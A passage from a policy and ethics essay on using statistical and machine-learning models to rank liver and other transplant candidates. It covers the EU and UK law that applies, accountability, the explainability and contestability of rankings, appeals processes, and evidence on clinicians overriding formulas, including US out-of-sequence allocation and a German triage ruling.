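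The word "solely" in Article 22 matters for transplants because doctors decide whether to accept a liver, so an agency could say that a person makes the final decision. But nobody decides the order of the list case by case, and if a patient never gets an offer, her doctor has nothing to accept. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A patient could argue the same about an organ ranking. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's version of Article 22, relaxing the limits on automated decisions in general but keeping stricter ones for decisions that use health data.

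The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can qualify by being a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, such as those on medical devices. It can also qualify by having a use that the Act lists in Annex III.

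Emergency triage is on that list. The draft guidelines, which aren't binding, give as an example an AI system that prioritises patients in an emergency department, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's analysis, *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). A hospital might avoid Article 22 by having a doctor make the final decision, but a doctor's review doesn't take a listed system out of the AI Act's high-risk class.

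Annex III of the EU AI Act doesn't mention organ allocation. A ranking model might still count as high-risk, either under the entry for systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential services, including healthcare, or as a medical device. Both classifications are open to dispute. For example, a liver candidate is already eligible for a transplant, and the model only determines her place in the order.

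A high-risk system must also be an "AI system", as datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Act's definition requires a system to infer from its inputs how to produce an output, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Stanford's formula would probably fall outside the definition. The Commission's 2025 guidance on the definition suggests that some uses of linear and logistic regression do too, although regressions learn their weights from data. Two liver scores could do the same harm and the Act might apply only to the one that uses a neural network, which makes little sense from a patient's point of view.

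The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They include requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and registration. An amending law, in force since July 2026 according to The National Law Review, postponed them to December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to August 2028 for systems that qualify as regulated products. Systems already in use when the duties begin may have longer to comply, though datalawgy reports that those meant for public authorities must do so by August 2030 in any case.

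American law focuses on discrimination. A 2024 regulation under the Affordable Care Act forbids health programmes that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The rule covers paper triage charts as well as neural networks. From May 2025 it also required these programmes to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

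This duty to search could miss bias in tools that don't use race or sex as an input. MELD 3.0 uses sex, so a hospital would have to examine it, even though the extra points for women correct an error. The SOFA score for intensive care doesn't use race, so a hospital wouldn't have to look for how its use of creatinine can lower Black patients' priority. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but somebody would have to notice the problem first.

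None of these laws guarantees compensation, and negligence law may not help much either. A patient with a wrongly low score has usually lost only a chance of a liver. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake cut a man's chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords awarded him nothing for the lost chance, because he would probably not have survived even without the mistake. A liver patient whose correct score would have given her a 40% chance of a transplant could face the same obstacle in a British court.

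### What the adopting body should take on

Since the law leaves so much open, a body that adopts a model should publicly commit to certain duties before using it, starting with naming an owner. Suppose an agency buys a model from a company, hospitals supply the data, and one hospital records bilirubin in the wrong units. The company blames the data, the hospital says nobody told it which units to use, and the monitoring committee says its job is to count deaths. A named owner has to answer to the patients no matter who is right, and can recover the cost from the company or hospital later.

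The holder of a senior post in the agency should be accountable for the ranking, not the surgeon who speaks to the patient. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a small pilot survey, one respondent similarly wanted the hospital or health trust to be responsible, with strict rules on what it buys. The agency also needs a contract that lets it inspect the model. Rueda and colleagues cite a warning that companies that aren't accountable for their algorithms have an incentive to make them more complex and harder to inspect.

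The agency should publish each group's results alongside what it predicted beforehand. Suppose tests predict that cancer patients will get 10 offers a month, but they get 2 or 3. After three months the agency would count about 7 offers where it expected 30. Chance alone would typically move that count by five or six, so the agency would have strong evidence of a fault. If it published only total deaths, the fault could stay hidden for years.

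It should also set a deadline for acting on such evidence. In this example, cancer patients miss about 90 offers a year, so they would miss about 45 if the agency corrected the model in six months and about 360 if it took four years, roughly as long as the UK took to correct its score for cancer. A deadline could lead statisticians to rush out a bad repair, so the agency should only have to decide by then whether to repair the model, suspend it, or publish its reasons for believing that the ranking is correct.

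Finally, someone must have the authority to suspend the rule without waiting for the next committee meeting. Rahimzadeh and colleagues cite Ben Green's warning that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed algorithms if they rest on a false assumption that the oversight works. Oversight by an official who receives monthly reports but can't stop the model would have this problem. Whoever has the authority also needs a replacement rule ready, since livers will keep arriving while statisticians look for the fault. Going back to the old rule for everyone could cause more deaths if the model is still better for most patients. If the fault affects only cancer patients, a fixed share of livers could instead be reserved for them until the model is fixed, as the UK already does for patients with variant syndromes.

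## Must patients be able to understand and contest the ranking?

An agency can take responsibility for a ranking it can't explain. It could test a neural network every month, withdraw it if deaths rose, and compensate the patients it had harmed, yet still be unable to tell a woman why the last liver went to someone else. Philosophers disagree about whether the agency owes her an explanation.

### Lithium and livers

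In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that in medicine, tested accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods, but they had evidence that both drugs worked. Explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because a plausible theory predicted that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London thinks that always preferring simpler models to more accurate ones would similarly lead to deaths. He would still limit each model to tasks on which it has been tested, and compare it with usual care first.

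Rueda and colleagues object that this overlooks decisions about who gets a scarce resource. If a hospital gives its only liver to one patient, another may die, and they think the patient who was passed over is entitled to ask on what basis the hospital chose.

A patient offered lithium can refuse it, or stop taking it if it doesn't help, but a liver candidate never agreed to the model and will never learn whether she would have gained more than the person who got the liver.

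An agency can tell a patient it passed over that another patient was likely to gain three more years of life. That is a reason for the decision, and the agency can give it even if its model is opaque, as long as the model's forecasts are accurate. Because treatment is being rationed, she has a claim to know what the agency is aiming at and why she should trust the forecast. It takes a further argument to show that she must also know how the model reached the forecast.

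One such argument is that the model may have used something it shouldn't. A patient who loses a lottery gets no reasons either, but she can be sure that her address didn't count against her. Rueda and colleagues warn that a neural network can pick up a patient's address or occupation indirectly from other data, even if its programmers left them out. Comparing results between groups would catch some of this but not all, because a model can perform similarly across groups and still discriminate against an individual (Huang and Grote, 2026, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*).

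Rueda and colleagues think opacity matters less when everyone will eventually get the resource, as when three livers are available for three candidates. There are rarely enough livers for everyone, and even when there are, the order matters if someone could die before her turn.

The public may be closer to London's view. Rueda and colleagues cite experiments in which people valued both accuracy and explanation but chose accuracy when they had to pick one for scarce treatments. Most members of two citizens' juries made the same choice for kidney transplants, though they preferred explanation in criminal justice. But these people were mostly judging a rule in advance, and a patient who has already missed out on a liver may see it differently.

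### Explaining the rule, the result and the aim

People use "explanation" for several things that a patient might want. For the UK's benefit score, short examples (with invented scores) would be:

- **The whole rule:** "We offer each liver first to the compatible adult we expect to gain the most days of life from it over five years."
- **One result:** "Your score for Tuesday's liver was 700. If your bilirubin had been 90 instead of 60, your score would have been 950."
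- **The objective:** "We count days of life because we think everyone's days matter equally, and we stop at five years because we had few longer records."

The first statement would still be true if a neural network made the forecasts. A patient could also know exactly how the computer calculated 700 without knowing why it stops counting after five years.

Even a one-sentence description of the rule can be inaccurate. NHS Blood and Transplant has told the public that the scheme helps to place a liver with "the patient most likely to benefit from it", but the scheme ranks patients by how many years they can expect to gain. A patient with a 60% chance of gaining five years is less likely to benefit than one who is certain to gain one year, but she would rank higher because her expected gain is three years.

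The bilirubin example is a counterfactual explanation, which tells someone what change in her data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote distinguish between using these explanations for recourse, which means getting a better decision next time, and using them to contest a past decision. Recourse suits a rejected job applicant, who can get more experience, but it suits liver patients badly because, under a rule that favours people in danger, they would often have to get sicker to rank higher.

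A patient who is passed over first needs a justification of the ranking's objective. The agency can publish that justification once for everyone, and it doesn't depend on how complicated the model is. The patient also needs to see the facts the model used about her and the score it produced, so that she can spot mistakes. She has little need for the model's weights, but someone able to check them needs access to them.

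Huang and Grote describe a similar division of labour, in which experts test a model and the public is entitled to assurance that the tests took place and met a proper standard. That assurance is worth more if the experts include critics. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), Attia, Rowe and colleagues, including Ewen Harrison, argued for algorithms that patients and doctors can readily understand. Harrison's team had built the online calculator that Sarah Meredith found.

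### What a simple score gives up

Rueda and colleagues accept that the most accurate models are often the hardest to explain, but they don't think this trade-off is inevitable, and they point to medical systems that are both accurate and explainable. In the transplant research described earlier, the trade-off is often small. Ranking heart patients with a neural network gained less than 1% more life-years than ranking them with regressions, and neural networks were about as good as a regression at predicting which of two kidneys from the same donor would last longer.

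A simple score tends to do nearly as well as a complex model when the records consist of a few dozen measurements doctors already know are important, and when much of the outcome depends on things nobody wrote down. No model can use a patient's frailty if it isn't in her records. Complex models help more when the data are scans, where the useful pattern may be spread over thousands of pixels, or when there are enough records to reveal unusual combinations of risks.

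In the simulation, keeping MELD led to about 418 more deaths a year than using decision trees, but a requirement to explain the ranking would not necessarily rule out the trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and staff can follow a patient's path through it if the tree isn't too large. The trees also predicted which patients would become too ill for a transplant, which MELD was not built to do.

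Rueda and colleagues ask agencies to consider what is lost by not using an opaque model. But they don't state how much accuracy they would give up, so it is hard to know when they would accept such a model. In the heart simulation, the neural network gained 22 more life-years a month than the simpler ranking, or 264 a year. If ten added life-years count as one life saved, refusing the network would mean saving about 26 fewer lives a year across the United States. That estimate relies on the simulation's optimistic assumptions. For kidneys, the test showed no clear advantage to give up.

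Explanation can also save lives by exposing a model's faults. Researchers built a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. They died less often only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care could have denied it to them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

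London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different question. This is true, but testing its accuracy on hospital records would not have revealed the danger. Predictions of survival on a transplant waiting list can mislead in the same way, because they also depend on whom doctors chose to treat.

Whether this advantage outweighs a loss of accuracy depends on the size of each. Suppose an opaque model would save 26 more lives a year than a simple one for five years, or 130 in total, and each model has a 20% chance of a hidden fault that causes 60 deaths a year. Staff would find the fault after one year in the simple model and after four in the opaque one. The three extra years would add an expected 36 deaths, so the opaque model would still be better. If it saved only five more lives a year, or 25 in total,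 the simple model would be better.

Another option is to keep the complex model and add an approximate explanation afterwards. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that such explanations can help doctors understand a system, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. That may be enough for a surgeon deciding whether to accept a liver, but a candidate who wants to prove that her ranking is wrong needs a more reliable explanation.

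### Trying out the rule

A public calculator lets patients test a rule without seeing how it works internally. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) calls this "what-if" access. Huang and Grote similarly propose letting people query a model a limited number of times.

Suppose a 31-year-old enters her test results and gets a score of 700. She changes only her age, to 62, and the score rises to 1,250. She now knows, without seeing a formula, that being young counts heavily against her. She could learn this in the same way if a neural network produced the score.

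It matters that the patient chooses the questions herself, because an agency could truthfully tell her that a higher bilirubin would have got her the liver and leave out that being 62 would have too. Huang and Grote call this danger "explanation hacking". They also show why a few queries may not be enough. A job applicant might find that neither being white nor being a man would have got her an interview, but being both would. With five suspect characteristics, there are 31 combinations to try.

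Existing transplant tools often describe patients' outcomes rather than explain their ranking. The *Liver Waiting List Outcomes Calculator* from SRTR, the American transplant registry, shows what has happened to patients on the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Winton Centre* paper describes a planned tool to show how various factors affect patients' outcomes after joining the list. These tools could help someone decide about treatment, but a patient who wants to understand her place in the ranking also needs to know what scores have recently led to offers.

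One drawback of calculators is that doctors can use them to find out which test results or treatments would move a patient up. They are also more useful for spotting a possible error than for proving a particular ranking wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues show that combining common explanation methods with people's intuitions can reveal only that a model makes a mistake in a person's case or a similar one. For example, a patient without cancer might enter an imaginary tumour and see her predicted survival on the waiting list go up. The model must be wrong somewhere, but the error could be in its forecast for cancer patients, and her own score could be correct.

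### What a candidate could contest

Patients can often avoid an AI diagnosis by asking a doctor to diagnose them instead. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* (2026) says that patients should be able to decline AI where feasible, but that a right to refuse means little without a reasonable alternative. A liver candidate who refuses the national ranking has almost no alternative. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (2026) distinguishes this kind of exit from voice (influence over a system's purposes) and contestability (the ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it). Because liver candidates have so little ability to exit, voice and contestability matter more.

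Wrong data are the easiest thing to contest. If the computer has a woman's bilirubin as 40 and her blood test result was 400, she can show the mistake without knowing anything about the model. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) quotes an argument that people can challenge a decision only on the basis of how it was made, but this case is an exception. She does have to be able to see her record, and *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a 2026 review, recommends accessible ways for patients to check and correct their records.

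She might also have an unusual condition that the model leaves out, such as repeated infections of the bile ducts. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They compare it to the earlier drafts of an essay that a student accused of cheating shows her professor. The model's forecast may be the best possible from the facts it had and still be wrong about her because an important fact was missing.

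Their third ground for a challenge is that equally good models disagree. Suppose statisticians train 100 models that differ only in arbitrary settings and are equally accurate overall. For one liver, 60 rank a woman above a man and 40 rank him above her. Either 40 or 60 of the models are wrong, depending on who should come first, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about these two patients.

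This is a good reason to review a refused loan, because the bank can lend to both people. It is a much weaker reason to review the allocation of one liver, because whichever patient the agency chose, the other could make a similar complaint. The agency would do better to deal with disagreement between the models beforehand, by averaging them or drawing lots when they are almost evenly split.

Someone who thinks the UK score should count more than five years is objecting to the weights, not claiming that the computer made a mistake about her. Freiesleben and colleagues set such disputes aside, and Huang and Grote treat them as questions about whether the agency should use the model at all.

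A woman who thinks the computer passed her over for a liver may have been first in line when her own doctors refused the offer. British hospitals accepted for the named patient only about half of the livers offered through the main adult pathway. *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* argues that patients should be able to contest the division of labour between the system and health professionals, as well as bias, performance and the use of personal data. A liver candidate's hospital should therefore tell her about refused offers and explain why it refused them.

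### Who should hear the appeal?

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a credible review of a decision needs an impartial reviewer, a fixed timetable, an explanation and a remedy. The reviewer must have access to the full record, and the organisation being challenged shouldn't be able to decide which cases the reviewer hears.

These requirements suggest different routes for different complaints. Hospital staff could correct a wrong blood result within a day or two, and patients could turn to an outside official if staff refused. Specialists from other hospitals could judge an unusual condition. Complaints about weights belong in a review of the whole rule, where other patients can respond. The UK's recent review was one such route, and the British Liver Trust said it would include the views of patients and the public.

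Speed matters when patients contest a ranking because livers continue to be allocated in the meantime. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists a dispute over an Arkansas home care algorithm that took seven years, and few liver candidates could wait that long.

Formal ways to contest AI outputs are still uncommon in related fields. *Pre-Deliberative Contestability for AI in Health Technology Assessment* (2026) reports that, at the agencies that assess whether health services should pay for treatments, nobody has a specific way to challenge AI-derived evidence before it reaches their committees. Some laws do let individuals challenge decisions. According to *The Right to Explanation in AI* (2025), Quebec's Law 5 lets patients ask for the main factors behind a decision and put their case to a person who can review it, but only if the decision was exclusively automated.

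### The person who moves down

According to *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, a right to contest a decision about medical treatment must be proportional to the burden it places on other people. Contesting a diagnosis may take up a doctor's time, whereas a transplant appeal may prevent another patient from getting a liver.

When a patient successfully contests wrong data, anyone displaced by the correction has little ground to object. Suppose a correction moves a woman from fifth place to first, and the man who was first dies waiting. His death is as bad as hers would have been, but he was ahead of her only because of an error. But if the error is found after he has received the liver, nobody can take it back, and giving her extra priority for the time she lost would take a later liver from someone who gained nothing from the mistake. The agency should correct her score from then on and compensate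 her in some other way.

Appeals about unusual conditions are harder to judge fairly because a doctor who knows the patient describes her suffering to the panel, but usually nobody can name the patient who will lose out, since the ranking changes with every liver. That other patient may also have a condition that the model leaves out. One panel member could speak for everyone else on the list. The panel should also publish its reasons, without naming the patient, so that the next appeal about the same condition is decided the same way.

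Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. For livers, the first standard should be low and the second much higher. A serious possibility of error is enough to justify checking a record, which takes perhaps an hour. Moving a patient up could cause another patient to die, so the panel should have good evidence that the new ranking would be better. While the panel decides, livers should go to patients in the existing order unless the mistake is obvious.

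A successful appeal about weights would affect far more people. If a 31-year-old persuaded a panel to count 20 years of survival instead of five, thousands of comparisons between younger and older patients could change, and the older patients would have had no chance to reply. The panel should therefore pass her argument to the body that sets the rule.

Appeals also favour patients who are well informed, or whose doctors have time to help. An agency can reduce this advantage by checking whether the error behind each successful appeal affects other patients. If a patient shows that her hospital sent bilirubin results in the wrong units, statisticians should check the results of every patient from that hospital, including those too ill to appeal.

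## What does human judgement add?

Appeals let people reconsider a decision that a model has made. They may notice something the model missed, so that patients do better. It may also be worth having a person decide who lives even if patients do no better. Patient outcomes can show whether doctors improve on a model, but not whether a human decision has value of its own or how many deaths that value could outweigh.

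### Seventy years of comparisons

Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) set the pattern for later research. A clinician and a formula predict the same outcome for the same people, such as whether a patient will recover, and researchers count which was right more often. Meehl distinguished collecting facts from combining them. A nurse's impression that a patient is confused can go into a formula as a number, so the comparison is only about whether a clinician or a formula should combine the facts. He found about 20 studies, and in all but one the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

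Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, gathered 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. More experienced clinicians did not close the gap, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from interviews.

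In many of the studies, neither doctors nor formulas were clearly more accurate. A hospital that replaced its doctors' forecasts with a formula would often gain little accuracy but seldom lose much. In liver allocation, a formula already ranks patients, so it matters more whether doctors can improve a formula's ranking by correcting it.

### The broken leg

Meehl's example of a good reason to correct a statistical prediction is a professor whose broken leg keeps him from his usual Friday film. The broken leg almost settles the question by itself, anyone can check it, and it is too rare to appear in a table of cinema visits. The same can happen with liver patients. Suppose a scan this morning shows that the cancer of the man ranked first has spread beyond his liver. The computer has only last week's records, and nobody needs a study to know that he should not get the liver. A surgeon who wants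 to move a patient up because he is "a fighter" doesn't have this kind of evidence, since she can't check that he is one and doesn't know how much it matters.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. This is partly because real exceptions are rare. Suppose that 1,000 rankings include 10 real exceptions, and that doctors spot 9 of them but also wrongly see an exception in 5% of the other 990 cases. They will override the formula about 59 times and be right in 9 of them, or about 15%.

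Doctors also learn little from their mistakes. Every patient is unusual in some way, so a doctor looking for a reason to help one will probably find it. When she gets a patient moved up the list, she never meets the person who would otherwise have had the liver. If her patient is well five years later, she will remember a success, even if he would have been just as well after waiting another six months.

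Doctors' overrides can be wrong more often than right and still do more good than harm, because the stakes can differ. If each of the 9 right overrides gains eight years of life and each of the 50 wrong ones loses one year, the doctors add 22 years in total. A mistaken override may well do little harm when it swaps two patients with nearly equal scores. An agency therefore has to record what overrides gain and lose as well as how often they are right.

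Some exceptions turn up often enough for officials to write them into the rules. OPTN's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* proposed clearer requirements for American patients with portopulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the lungs' arteries linked to liver disease) and more guidance on polycystic liver disease. MELD scores can understate how urgently such patients need a transplant. A doctor who notices a new kind of exception can help later patients as well as her own, because officials can add it to the rules. But until they do, there may be too few cases for anyone to check whether she was right.

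### Doctors with a model beside them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions, which they could follow or ignore, and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not reliably do so. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they were reading. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to combine them.

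The clinical history helped the doctors, and the AI didn't have it. This counts in the doctors' favour, but it is also a reason to give the model the history, if someone can record it in a form the model can use.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. If this holds for transplants, doctors' overrides are most likely to do harm when the model is better than the doctors, which is the premise of the argument for deferring to it.

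But most of these experiments gave people an AI's advice and left every decision to them. People might do better if they followed a model's ranking by default and overrode it only when they knew a decisive fact that the model lacked. Two real schemes, one American and one British, give some idea of how much depends on the way an agency organises overrides.

### Skipping the list

In the United States, regional organ procurement organisations recover organs from donors and are supposed to offer them to hospitals in the order of the ranked list. Each refusal takes time, and an organ deteriorates while it is outside a body. Staff who fear that nobody will accept an organ in time sometimes leave the list and offer it directly to a hospital they expect to say yes, a practice called allocation out of sequence.

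Skipping patients on the waiting list used to be rare, at around 1% of allocations, according to Anagnostides and colleagues. For kidneys, the share rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023. A *New York Times* investigation, reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), found that officials skipped patients for nearly 20% of transplants in 2024. One kidney went to a man 3,557 places below the patient who should have had the first offer.

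The practice has since become less common. The *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, gives a median share of 15.5% across procurement organisations for the year to November 2025. The medians were 18.5% for kidneys, 16.1% for livers and 4.9% for hearts. Anagnostides and colleagues report that the overall share had fallen to 9% by early 2026, after federal officials began examining these allocations closely. That is less than half the 2024 share but still many times the old share.

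Procurement organisations defend the practice mainly as a way to rescue organs. AOPO, their trade association, calls it a "rescue pathway" and says that hospitals turn down many organs from older or sicker donors. Regulators have also monitored how many organs each organisation wastes. Anagnostides and colleagues add that one offer to a willing hospital is much less work than hundreds of offers down a list, and that staff may favour hospitals they have a good relationship with.

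Skipping a patient does her no harm if the organ would otherwise have been discarded. But if she or someone just below her would have accepted it in time, the override took the organ from that person without preventing any waste. The total number of out-of-sequence transplants can't be used to tell these cases apart, because every one looks like a success for the person who got the organ.

The best evidence on whether out-of-sequence allocation saves organs comes from research by Mohan and colleagues, quoted in *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan* (Lynch, 2025). Between 2020 and 2023, procurement organisations that increased their out-of-sequence allocation of kidneys saw no associated change in how many they discarded. If staff had mostly been saving kidneys from being discarded, one would expect the organisations that did much more of it to discard fewer.

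Out-of-sequence offers may still have saved some kidneys. An organisation that starts recovering kidneys from older donors may have to skip the list more often and also discard more kidneys, and the extra discards could hide any that were saved by skipping the list. The recent fall in out-of-sequence offers allows another test. If these offers were saving many kidneys, the share that goes unused should have risen as the offers became rarer. In a memo written for HRSA, Lynch asks officials to watch for such a rise.

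OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* acknowledges that the patients who are passed over lose their chance of an organ to which the system had matched them. According to the *Times* investigation, the people who received these organs were often less ill and had waited less time, and some weren't on the list at all. Anagnostides and colleagues cite research in which the practice tended to favour more affluent patients. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if staff call the hospitals that answer quickly and accept most offers, the patients of those hospitals benefit.

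Experts even disagree about whether the procurement organisations were allowed to skip patients. Anagnostides and colleagues say that official policy lets them do so when an organ is at risk. But HRSA told OPTN in February 2025 that the federal exception for avoiding waste applies only to transplant hospitals that have already received an organ the intended patient can't use. Lynch wrote that there should be no acceptable threshold for breaking the allocation rules.

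### The appeals panel

Britain's National Appeals Panel makes exceptions very differently. Since January 2011, it has considered patients who don't meet the standard criteria for joining the liver waiting list. Each of the UK's seven liver transplant centres has one vote, except the centre making the appeal. An adult's appeal normally succeeds if at least four centres support it.

The panel has its own criteria. A patient should have more than a 50% chance of living five years after a transplant with an acceptable quality of life. She should also either have more than a 9% chance of dying from liver disease within a year without a transplant, or have a poor quality of life that a transplant could improve but other treatment can't. The panel can also consider some patients whose liver cancers exceed the usual limits but seem likely to respond well.

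Between 2011 and 2020 it received appeals for 139 adults and approved 118, of whom 95 had a transplant. The most common reason the others did not was that they became too ill. Of the 95 who had a transplant, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five, compared with national figures of about 95% and 83% for a first planned transplant from a dead donor.

These patients fell outside the criteria but did at least as well as patients who met them, so the panel was evidently finding people whom the criteria wrongly excluded. That is good evidence for having an exceptions process, but weaker evidence that the panel's choices produced the most benefit. The 95 patients had a median age of 39 when they joined the list, well below the 53 or 58 typical of the patients whose records were used for the UK's benefit score, and younger patients might be expected to live longer after an operation. Their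 high survival also doesn't show how long they would have lived without a transplant, or how much someone else would have gained from the same liver. None of the 19 adults the panel turned down had a transplant, so nobody can tell whether it was right to refuse them.

| | Out-of-sequence offers, US | National Appeals Panel, UK |
|---|---|---|
| What the exception changes | Who gets a particular organ | Who may join the waiting list |
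| Who makes it | Staff at the organisation that has the organ | Other transplant centres, by vote |
| Standard | Staff's judgement that the organ may go unused | Written thresholds, with some discretion |
| Time allowed | Often hours | Usually five working days, or 12 hours for the most urgent patients |
| Scale | Nearly 20% of transplants in 2024 | 149 appeals in ten years, including 10 for children |
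| Evidence | No link between more skipping and fewer discarded kidneys | 90% of adults transplanted after an appeal were alive five years later |

The British panel's work was much easier in some respects. It could request documents and take time to consider them, while an American coordinator with a kidney on ice has to act quickly. Adding a patient to the liver list also only slightly lowers the other candidates' chances, and doesn't take a liver from any identifiable person.

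Still, some of the differences come from how the schemes were designed. The panel's members have to persuade colleagues from other centres, and the doctors who know the patient have no vote. American coordinators could choose the hospital themselves, without anyone else having to accept their reasons first. Both schemes used human judgement, so it can't by itself explain why one has a better record.

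### If the outcomes were the same

To isolate the claim that a human decision is valuable in itself, suppose that a doctor and a model would rank every patient identically for the next ten years, so that nobody's survival depends on which of them decides. Someone who still wants the doctor to decide must have a reason other than better results.

One argument for human judgement is that choosing who may die is a grave act, and whoever does it should understand that. A computer can rank a woman fifteenth without understanding that she is afraid or that she has a daughter. On this view, respecting her means, in part, that a person takes her possible death seriously before deciding against her, even if doing so doesn't change the decision.

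Another argument for human judgement is that the person deciding could one day be in the patient's place. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be liable to judgement themselves. A juror could one day be a defendant. A surgeon could likewise develop liver disease and wait on the same list, which a model will never do. The argument is about equality between the person who decides and the person who has to live with the decision, so it doesn't depend on the surgeon being wiser than the model.

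A third reason to keep human judgement is that it leaves room for mercy. A judge can spare someone a punishment that the law allows because of who he is and what he has been through, and many people think a system that never allowed this would be inhumane. But a judge who shortens one prisoner's sentence doesn't lengthen another's, whereas a doctor who gives a scarce liver to a young father out of pity takes it from a patient she hasn't met, whose story may be just as sad. If mercy has a place in allocation, it is probably in deciding what the rule should count, because it can then apply to everyone in the same position.

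Defenders of models can answer all three with the parity argument, since nobody makes such a judgement under a points formula either. Nobody considers the case of the woman in fifteenth place before her MELD score puts her there, so replacing MELD with a better model would not make this worse.

The reply is weaker in the UK, where the benefit score replaced doctors' choices among their patients. It also does not justify a model that would also take over decisions people still make, such as who joins the list and who deserves an exception.

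Another question is who needs to understand the weight of the decision. The members of a committee that adopts a rule know that some patients will die who would have lived under another rule. They can take that seriously, and they could get liver disease themselves. They will not have met the woman in fifteenth place, so this won't satisfy someone who believes that respect requires attention to her in particular. But a doctor who sits with her, explains what has happened and looks after her can give her much of that attention without choosing who gets the liver.

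Finally, anyone who values a human decision for its own sake has to say how much extra risk of death it justifies. Suppose that having doctors decide would lead to 5 extra deaths a year among 1,000 patients, lowering each patient's chance of survival by half a percentage point. Some might accept this, as people accept small risks for other things they value. Others would not, and since they are all on one waiting list, those who want a person to decide would be imposing the risk on those who don't. When the model is only slightly better, this is a real choice. But suppose the model would save 50 of the 1,000. The decision is grave because patients may die, so it is hard to see how its gravity could be a reason to let those 50 die.

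### A German ruling on triage

In an order published in November 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law on rationing intensive care. Some doctors welcomed the ruling as a defence of professional judgement. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the Hesse medical journal *Hessisches Ärzteblatt*, went much further than the court. It said that a law can never regulate triage, because each decision needs careful judgement of the individual case, guided by medicine, ethics, humanity and responsibility.

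During the pandemic, people with severe disabilities brought a case to the same court, which in 2021 told the legislature to protect disabled people if intensive care ran short. Parliament responded with a law in 2022. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025), the law applied to shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease. It required doctors to decide only by a patient's current, short-term chance of survival and not by disability, age or frailty. It forbade them to take treatment from one patient to give it to another, and it generally required two experienced doctors to examine the patients independently and agree.

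Doctors then challenged the law. The court held that the law interfered with their freedom of occupation, which includes the freedom to choose a suitable treatment and how to carry it out. Only a valid law can permit such interference, and the court found that the federal parliament had no power to make this one. The court therefore did not decide whether the law's content was acceptable. Two of the eight judges dissented.

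The doctors had also argued that the law violated their freedom of conscience, an argument closer to the idea that a person must make these decisions. The court rejected that claim because the doctors had described their work in general, not particular treatment decisions. It left open whether a doctor could win with a specific case.

The ruling thus gives doctors some protection against imposed rules, but not a right to decide by their own judgement. According to the Library of Congress, the court said that each state could pass similar rules if they met the requirements of the 2021 decision. The Senat von Berlin's *Gesetzentwurf zur sogenannten Triage* (2025) records that in 2022 Berlin's health department had said only the federal government could propose such a law. Disabled people therefore had reason to fear that each level of government would refer them to the other. In *Triage-Entscheidung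 des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for disabled people urged the states to agree on uniform rules at once.

The doctors feared that a rule would stop them from judging each case properly, while the disabled patients feared that doctors using their own judgement would count their disabilities against them. The case concerned intensive care and a law written in words, so it doesn't settle whether a state could require doctors to follow a statistical ranking of transplant candidates.

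### When people prefer the program

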